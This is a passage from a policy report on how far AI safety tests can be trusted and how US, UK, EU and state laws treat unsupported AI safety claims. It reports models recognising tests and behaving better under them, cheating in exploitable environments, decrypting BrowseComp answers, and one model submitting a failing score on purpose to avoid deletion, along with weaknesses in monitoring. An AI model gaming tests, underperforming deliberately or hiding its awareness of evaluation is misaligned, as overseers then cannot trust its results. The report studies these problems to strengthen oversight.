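Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

For 3,000 clean attempts, the bound is 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, the clean result is still compatible with up to 10,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, but this test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need 30 million clean attempts. At the price assumed earlier, that would cost about $190 million if the tasks were as long as those in Mercor's office test.

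So a failure rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. OpenAI advertised that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases. If that result came from 30 attempts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. If it came from 3,000, the true rate could be only as high as 0.1%.

Fire laboratories burn far fewer specimens. Even if all three smoke seals in the earlier example had passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% under the exact formula. Engineers can rely on such small samples because they know a lot about how materials burn, and because factory checks keep later batches similar. AI developers understand much less about why a model refuses a request, so they depend more on the number of tests.

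The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue of AI tests. Anthropic's suite of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 consisted of "many similar variants of three core scenarios" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that behaves well in one variant will probably behave well in the next, so a thousand variants provide far less evidence than a thousand independent attempts. The calculation assumes, too, that the product stays the same, but AI products often change after testing.

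Finally, the attempts must match the conditions of real use. Attackers, for instance, don't choose their requests at random. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, describes an automated test of Fable 5.1 in which an attacker that could make 400 calls and rewind the conversation got harmful results 4.5% of the time. Testers can imitate attackers, at least partly. Test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is a harder problem because the model may behave differently once it recognises the test.

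### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method taken from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025). The researcher loads a finished exchange into the model's context, then asks the model whether the exchange came from an evaluation or from real use.

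In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did something similar at OpenAI on a large scale. They gave fresh copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of its earlier work. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. They relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the mislabelled real conversations came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

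A model that can recognise a test when asked may not have been thinking about being tested while taking it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly working against its developers), 1.2% of runs on tests for cheating, and 0.018% of real conversations.

But a model may notice a test without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed awareness of them in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy institute IAPS. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed awareness in 11% of interactions. A tester who reads only what the models write could conclude that recognition is declining when it is increasing.

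Researchers therefore also look at the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple statistical classifier trained on that activity could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer of each, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but the classifier could be responding to the prompts' format rather than to anything like a belief about being tested.

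Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 has a more demanding measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means test awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

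### Whether recognition changes behaviour

We cannot tell from the 43% figure whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. A model might recognise every test and still behave the same everywhere, in which case recognition would not weaken the evidence.

Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't is a weak way to find out whether suspicion changes its behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the most blatant hazards may have both looked like tests and been easy to refuse. In another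 episode, a model noted that it was probably in an evaluation, guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with a hazardous pour.

An experiment can separate these explanations by keeping the task the same and changing what the model believes, most easily by telling it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then told them in one added sentence that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's changed little (57% against 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, which suggests that its good behaviour elsewhere came partly from spotting traps. The author calls the work very tentative, as it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single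 environment.

By contrast, a broader study by Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models it covered did worse in tests than in comparable real use. The study used long tasks in which a model meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

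This could explain the robot's pour. A model may continue despite a warning if it thinks the test measures whether it can finish a job, but may stop if it thinks the test measures caution. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) draws the same distinction between tests of what a model can do and tests of what it is willing to do, and its subtitle states the result, "Capabilities Framing Predicts Compliance".

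The results of these experiments also depend on wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built for this research, with a marker behaviour that shows when it is reacting to a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because deployed models can still be tested.

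Researchers can also suppress a model's internal patterns associated with tests. Anthropic suppressed the pattern for "fake or suspicious content" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the same kind of intervention increased that model's cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

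These are the most direct experiments, but they may change more than the model's belief that it is being tested. A model that has become less alert to suspicious content may also be less suspicious of a malicious user, and it would then cooperate with misuse for a reason unrelated to tests.

The evidence shows that test conditions can alter behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the model, the task and what the model infers the tester wants. This rules out a standard correction, such as doubling every measured failure rate. Tests made the behaviour of the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied look worse than it was in use, while an obvious test could make Fable 5.2's behaviour look several times better.

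### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. It used clues such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car ran at speed. The software kept the pollution controls fully working during the test, but on the road the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Independent researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

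Volkswagen's engineers had to write test detection into the software, but an AI model may be able to recognise a test without being programmed to. Its training text can include descriptions of tests, which is why Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that companies filter this material out. Cam concedes that the case for filtering still rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. A model can also recognise tests through its general skill at recognising kinds of text. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

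If a company rewards good behaviour mainly in artificial training scenarios, the model can learn to behave well when it sees signs of one, even if nobody intends this. Hobbhahn says many of the internal patterns that became stronger during Sonnet 4.5's alignment training had to do with tests or fakery.

Some models recognise a test and then use that knowledge to get the answers. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

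Investigators could look for the code that Volkswagen's cars used to detect a test and ask who had written it, just as they could ask who put the extra boards in Celotex's test wall. But an AI model may pass a test misleadingly without anyone having cheated, and a law that punished only deliberate cheating would miss this. A duty to show that test results hold in real use would apply whether or not anyone had cheated. This would be harder to show for an AI model than for a car, because deception is harder to measure than exhaust fumes.

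### Making the test look like real use

One response is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They used another model to play the user and simulate the computer's responses, and they closely copied Claude Code's tools and instructions to make the setting look authentic.

To check how realistic the simulation was, they took ordinary tasks from records of their own staff using Claude Code and ran them through it. The best of the three Claude models they asked could tell the simulated version from the real one only 62% of the time, which is a good result given that guessing would give 50%. But the models could still pick out the sabotage tests, often because the work was unusually sensitive. A more realistic simulation can't solve that, since a test of sabotage has to offer something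 worth sabotaging. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion does less damage if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would be suspicious there too.

They found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, including GPT-5. They acknowledge that their tests would have missed a model that commits sabotage only when it is highly confident of escaping detection.

OpenAI's method avoids invented scenarios by using real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Williams and colleagues had an unreleased model write the next reply in these conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the reconstructions as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of disallowed content later changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did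 so in 7 of the 13.

The method performed less well when little changed. For GPT-5.4, it beat a simple forecast of no change on only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the reconstruction did not match the live product closely enough.

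Tasks that use tools are harder to reconstruct. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model send real emails or edit live systems to see whether it does damage, so another model simulates the tools' results. When this simulator had no extra help, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook its version for the real one 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator a copy of the original code, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

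Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. In deployment, at 10 million conversations a day, it would happen about once a day.

Outside evaluators also lack access to the private conversations used in OpenAI's best test. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance but a poor basis for a certificate. An independent body would need access to the private conversations to repeat OpenAI's test, or would have to watch OpenAI run it.

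### Monitoring after release

Like measuring a car's exhaust on the road, monitoring a model in use solves much of the realism problem, because the users and consequences are real. It also provides far more cases than any test. But a monitor can miss failures, so the rule of three needs adjusting. If the monitor catches a share s of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n uses with no alarm is about 3/(s × n). A monitor that catches one failure in ten makes the bound ten times as high, and a company usually doesn't know what share its monitor catches.

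UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Companies typically have one model review another's actions and written reasoning, which works less well if the reviewed model reveals less in its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such oversight possible are already weakening.

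Monitoring can improve later tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in use. But a failure has to happen in use before it can become a test, which may be tolerable for flattery or a badly written file but not for help with a biological weapon.

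*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* describes another problem, which is circular. To know whether a test is realistic enough, researchers need to compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in deployment, but they test before release to avoid having to learn from deployment. Data from an earlier model help only as far as the new model resembles it.

### Which claims a test can settle

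Test recognition weakens the evidence for some safety claims but not all, so Apollo Research (2026) is too sweeping when it argues that it "undermines the evidentiary basis for evaluations". A measured refusal rate on a defined set of requests remains testable even if the model recognises every request as a test, because the claim is only about that set. For example, when software connected to the models directly, Fable 5 responded safely in 94% of Anthropic's extended conversations about biological weapons and Fable 5.1 in 73%. On Anthropic's own website, the rate fell only from 92% to 89%. Someone with the same conversations, model version and settings could repeat the measurement and show whether a figure was false.

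Tests can also show that a model can do something dangerous, since it can't fake a working solution. They are much worse at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Even when a model doesn't fail on purpose, it may have failed only because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

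| Claim | What a pass supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused 98% of a named set of requests | The claim, for that version and those settings | Other requests and real users |
| The filter blocks a named set of requests | The claim, if the filter judges only the text | New wordings |
| The model can do a task | The claim, after one clear success | How reliably it can do it |
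| The model cannot do a task | These testers did not get it to | More effort, better tools, or a model that held back |
| The model behaves as well in use as in tests | Little without evidence from use | Rare cases and conditions nobody tried |
| The risk of catastrophic harm is low | At most some of the premises | The remaining premises and the judgement that joins them |

A pass gives the least support to broad claims about good behaviour. Anthropic trained a version of Opus to cheat, and it still passed the company's automated alignment tests with a slightly better overall score, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A fire test that passed a panel known to burn would be of little use for certifying other panels. Requiring tests to be tried on deliberately faulty models is therefore sensible, though a test that catches a fault planted by researchers may still miss one that arose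 by itself.

Sometimes a company should withhold a conclusion when a model recognises a test. Anthropic did not report full results for Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail and murder scenarios, because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the tests and the company did not trust the results to represent real situations. Withholding results is better than advertising a passing score, provided the company also drops any safety claim that depended on it.

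## Laws against false and unproven claims about AI

In the United States, general consumer protection law already requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims, including claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement and has brought cases against several smaller companies that sell AI products. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers, and these laws deal with false claims differently.

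### What counts as a reasonable basis

The FTC (1984) explained the rule, known as advertising substantiation, in a policy statement attached to its decision against Thompson Medical, which sold a pain-relief cream. An advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. Anyone who makes such a claim implies that they have grounds for it, and buyers would trust it less if they knew there were none. A company with no evidence has therefore misled its customers about the evidence, even if the product works.

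The duty also covers what an advertisement implies, if that reading is reasonable. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases is plainly an objective claim, and the company would need the test results to support it. Some readers would also take it to mean that the product almost never does this in real use, which would need much more evidence. "The world's most intelligent and aligned model" is harder to classify. A court might dismiss it as a boast, although "most aligned" looks more like a factual ranking when a company supports it with a test result.

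If an advertisement says "tests prove", the company must have tests that do. If it doesn't mention any particular kind of support, the FTC weighs six things:

- the type of claim;
- the product;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of getting the evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

The FTC wanted two well-controlled clinical trials to support the claim that Thompson's cream relieved pain. An AI developer that claims its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon should also have strong evidence, because of the consequences if the claim is wrong. Expert testing can take weeks, and its cost is a reason not to require it after every small change. The last factor is hard to apply because experts in AI testing haven't agreed on how much evidence is enough. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s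 AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note, says the standards are still developing and will probably require information about a model's training as well as its testing.

The FTC may use evidence that a company obtained after making a claim only to decide whether a case is worth bringing, whether a gap in the earlier evidence mattered, and how broad an order should be. Later evidence cannot replace evidence the company should have had when it made the claim. Under this rule, Kingspan's recent successful tests of K15 would not have excused its earlier claims, though they might have led to a narrower order.

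The FTC says that a self-regulatory group's endorsement does not automatically protect an advertiser, so an AI developer with a favourable audit would presumably still have to defend its own claims.

### Who proves what in court

The FTC can argue either that a claim is false, which it must then prove, or that the company had no reasonable basis for it. A federal court in Chicago explained the second argument in *FTC v. QT* (2006), a case about a bracelet sold as a pain remedy. The sellers had to show what evidence they had relied on, and the FTC then had to prove that this evidence was inadequate. The FTC did not need to run its own trials to show that the bracelet didn't work.

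Suppose an AI developer advertises that its model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests. It would have to produce its tests. If it had tried only 300 requests and seen no failures, an expert could explain that the true failure rate might still be as high as 1%, ten times what the advertisement implies. The FTC could win without testing the model itself. But it would still have to persuade the court, and it could lose if experts credibly disagreed about whether the developer's tests were adequate. Under prior approval, the same disagreement would probably keep the model off the market.

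The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. The main effect of a first case is often to put the company under stricter rules.

### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. On AI-generated text that was not academic, the tool was right about 53% of the time.

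When the FTC approved the final order, it noted that Workado had also said it developed the detector using blog posts and Wikipedia entries to make it more accurate for ordinary users. Even if the detector was 98% accurate on academic essays, that would not have supported a claim about its accuracy on marketing copy. Kingspan made the same kind of mistake when it used a test of one wall to sell insulation for other walls.

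The FTC accused Workado of making a claim that was false or misleading, or that it lacked the evidence to support at the time. Either charge would have been enough on its own. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the settlement order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *FTC's AI crackdown continues*.

The order that the FTC published for comment covers any Workado product that detects AI-generated or AI-altered text, images or video. To make a claim about how well such a product works, Workado must have, and keep, evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Within a day of making a claim, it must post a description of the evidence on the product's web pages. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years.

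"Timeliness" is the closest the order comes to requiring Workado to keep its evidence current. The order sets no expiry date, but an old test could become inadequate even if Workado never changed its detector, because AI developers keep releasing new models that write differently. A safety claim can go out of date in the same way. If attackers find a new way past a filter, last year's test no longer shows that the unchanged filter works.

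Workado's duty to post its evidence would also be useful for frontier AI (the most capable models). Customers and competitors can see when a company makes a claim about all writing but tested only academic essays, so the regulator doesn't have to find every mismatch itself. But the order binds only Workado. Other companies must have evidence for their claims but don't have to publish it.

### Face recognition and weapon scanners

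IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it advertised as free of racial and gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them.

The settlement requires competent and reliable testing before IntelliVision makes claims about accuracy or bias. The company must also document the tests, including the dates, the methods, the number of people in the images and any information that contradicts the results. That last item would have covered the cassette results that Arconic withheld. IntelliVision doesn't have to retest on a fixed schedule, but the dates make stale evidence easier to spot.

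In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively claimed its AI weapon scanners for schools and other public buildings could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. When the school increased the scanner's sensitivity, half of its alarms were false. A setting that catches more knives also stops more people carrying laptops, so detection and false-alarm rates mean little unless both are measured at the same setting. AI developers face a similar trade-off when they adjust a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

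Evolv settled without paying a fine. The order mainly forbids the company to misrepresent how well its scanners work, including their false-alarm rates and test results. It also lets some schools cancel their contracts. The order sets no timetable for new tests, but a claim could still become misleading if a software update changed a scanner's performance.

### The British rule

British advertisers have a similar duty under the CAP Code, the advertising industry's own rulebook. They must hold documentary evidence to prove an objective claim before they publish it. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. It can tell the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement but can't impose a fine. Since April 2025, separate legislation has let the Competition and Markets Authority fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide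 turnover for misleading consumers.

European law puts more of the burden of proof on the company. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a court can require a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient. Britain adopted this rule while it was an EU member. The rule would spare a regulator the second step in the QT case, where the FTC had to prove that the seller's evidence was inadequate.

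### California's SB 53

Advertising law applies only when a company makes a claim, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish information about their models. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

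Each large company has to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including setting danger thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and managing models it uses only internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

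The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The company sets its own test for when a modification is large enough to need a new report, and must explain that test in its framework.

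SB 53 also prohibits companies from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large companies also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

Catastrophic risk here means only the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o would almost certainly fall outside this definition.

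The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to AI developers above a revenue threshold. For them, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, though several violations could cost more. Developers below the threshold are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't face this penalty.

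Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. At one stage the bill also required audits, but only from 2030, to give enough AI auditors time to set up in business, according to another Assembly analysis. The final law requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit.

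SB 53 is easy to mistake for a substantiation duty because both deal with unsupported safety claims. They produce different results when the claim is about catastrophic risk and a large AI developer is involved:

| Situation | FTC substantiation duty | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true, but the company had no evidence | Breach | Probably no breach, unless the claim was misleading about the evidence |
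| The claim is false, but the company had good evidence | No breach, though the FTC could still try to show deception | No breach if the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| The claim is false and the evidence was poor | Breach | Breach if the error was material and the exception does not apply |
| The company makes no claim | No breach | Breach if it fails to publish a required framework or report |
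| The company breaks its own framework | Breach only if this made a claim deceptive | Breach |

The exception may indirectly create a weak requirement for evidence, since a company that ran no tests would struggle to show that a confident claim about its model was reasonable. But the exception matters only if the statement was false or misleading. The law does not specify who must prove that a statement was reasonable. If the company must, SB 53 will be closer to the FTC's rule in practice than it appears in the table.

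### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released alongside its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy.

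According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had promised in the framework to add safeguards to a model with that rating, to guard against it deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported both the group's claim and OpenAI's response.

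OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, which required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the report it published with the model. It had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests that its own experts reviewed, but said it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

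The Midas Project did not think OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends first on what its promise meant. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed the safeguards whether or not the model was autonomous. On OpenAI's reading, it needed them only if the model had long-range autonomy, which nobody knew how to measure directly. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would presumably have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework, whereas a substantiation duty would have required OpenAI to hold adequate evidence for its statement that the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy.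 An expert could then challenge the indirect tests.

OpenAI's admission that the wording was ambiguous shows a weakness in California's law. A company writes the framework that binds it, and can later defend itself by pointing to its own unclear drafting. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that wrote it. California could have told courts to treat safety frameworks the same way, which would have given companies a reason to write precisely.

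The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026 there was no public finding on whether OpenAI had broken SB 53 with this release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it applies to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

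The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was more ambitious. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, praised that bill for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. These requirements would have given the state grounds to act against a company whose framework was honest but inadequate. Before the bill became law, the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's approach.

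Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An independent auditor working inside the company has a better chance of finding a false statement than a state lawyer who sees only the published report, but only if the company hands over its unfavourable results, which Arconic failed to do.

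### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has not yet brought a substantiation case against a frontier AI company, but it is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. It started the inquiry in summer 2026 and has confirmed that it subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It sent the subpoenas on 14 October. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

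On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites an FTC spokesperson as saying that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. In documents for its planned share sale, it also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and by early December the FTC had not publicly accused either company of a violation.

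The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to safety claims. The FTC could use them, along with the safety records, to compare what a company told customers with the evidence it held at the time. Incidents alone would not show whether the company had a reasonable basis for its claim, because a thoroughly tested model might still fail in a rare way later, and a company with no incidents might have had no evidence for what it said.

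On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

California filed its own suit in November, after an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*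 (2026).

Part of the dispute is about access to evidence. The Attorney General had served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that the company answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even a state with subpoena powers can struggle to learn what an AI developer knew, so a duty to hold evidence should come with a deadline for producing it.

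### Would AI developers say less?

Penalties for false safety claims might lead AI developers to release fewer test results and make vaguer promises, because a company that makes no claims can't be penalized for false ones. That would leave everyone else worse informed. The risk is greatest for technical findings, which help outside researchers but do little to sell the product.

Suppose a company believes a result is 95% likely to be right. If the law imposed a $1 million penalty for every error, the expected cost of publishing the result would be $50,000, and many companies would keep such results to themselves. SB 53's good-faith exception removes most of that cost for a company that has done careful work, but the company still faces legal fees and the risk that a court will disagree about what was reasonable.

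The FTC's list of factors also makes some allowance for useful claims by including the benefits of a truthful claim. Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* supports this kind of weighing with the example of advertisements promoting the health benefits of cereal. The advertisements taught the public about nutrition and led other companies to compete on it, and they would have done little harm if the health information had been wrong.

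That argument does not apply well to a claim that a model can't help build a weapon, because a mistake could be disastrous. It applies much better to warnings. If a company reports that its model sometimes deceives users, the public gains a lot if the report is right and usually loses little if it is wrong. A regulator should therefore demand less evidence for a warning than for a reassurance. SB 53 doesn't make this distinction, although its exception would protect an honest and reasonable warning.

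Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether the penalty would discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk. One pointed out that companies already have reasons to avoid the subject, and the reply was that they can always have more. The commenter worried about this incentive still thought the penalty was beneficial overall if companies also had to publish enough detail, and thought SB 53 probably required this.

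Mandatory disclosure stops companies from avoiding the subject of safety. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments for each new model, but it does not prescribe which tests they must run or how detailed the summaries must be. Developers may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

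The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that companies may respond by making their frameworks vaguer. OpenAI was accused of breaking a fairly specific promise to add certain safeguards at a certain risk level. A company that had promised only to "apply appropriate safeguards" would have been much harder to accuse. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as basically requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, and if that is right, a company minimizes its legal risk by promising very little.

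Employees offer some protection against hidden results. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, they can report a large AI developer to the authorities if they believe it has made materially false statements about its framework or is not following it. But they can't report the developer for failing to do something it never promised to do.

A better disclosure rule would set the questions in advance. For each safety test, the company would state the exact version and settings, the number of attempts, the number of failures and any contrary results. It could answer "not tested", much as Kingspan could write "no performance determined" on its declaration for K15. Customers would at least know that the test had not been done, and a company could no longer avoid liability by leaving the subject out. It could still avoid an unwelcome result by not running the test, so the law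 would also have to require specific tests for the most dangerous abilities.

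## Approving software that changes under US medical rules and the EU AI Act

Before selling a device, makers of medical software in the United States can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on which changes they may make later and which tests each change must pass. This agreement, called a predetermined change control plan, partly answers the objection that prior approval can't work for software because a company would need permission for every update. The EU's AI Act also allows for planned changes, but it regulates the most capable models under separate rules.

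### How a change control plan works

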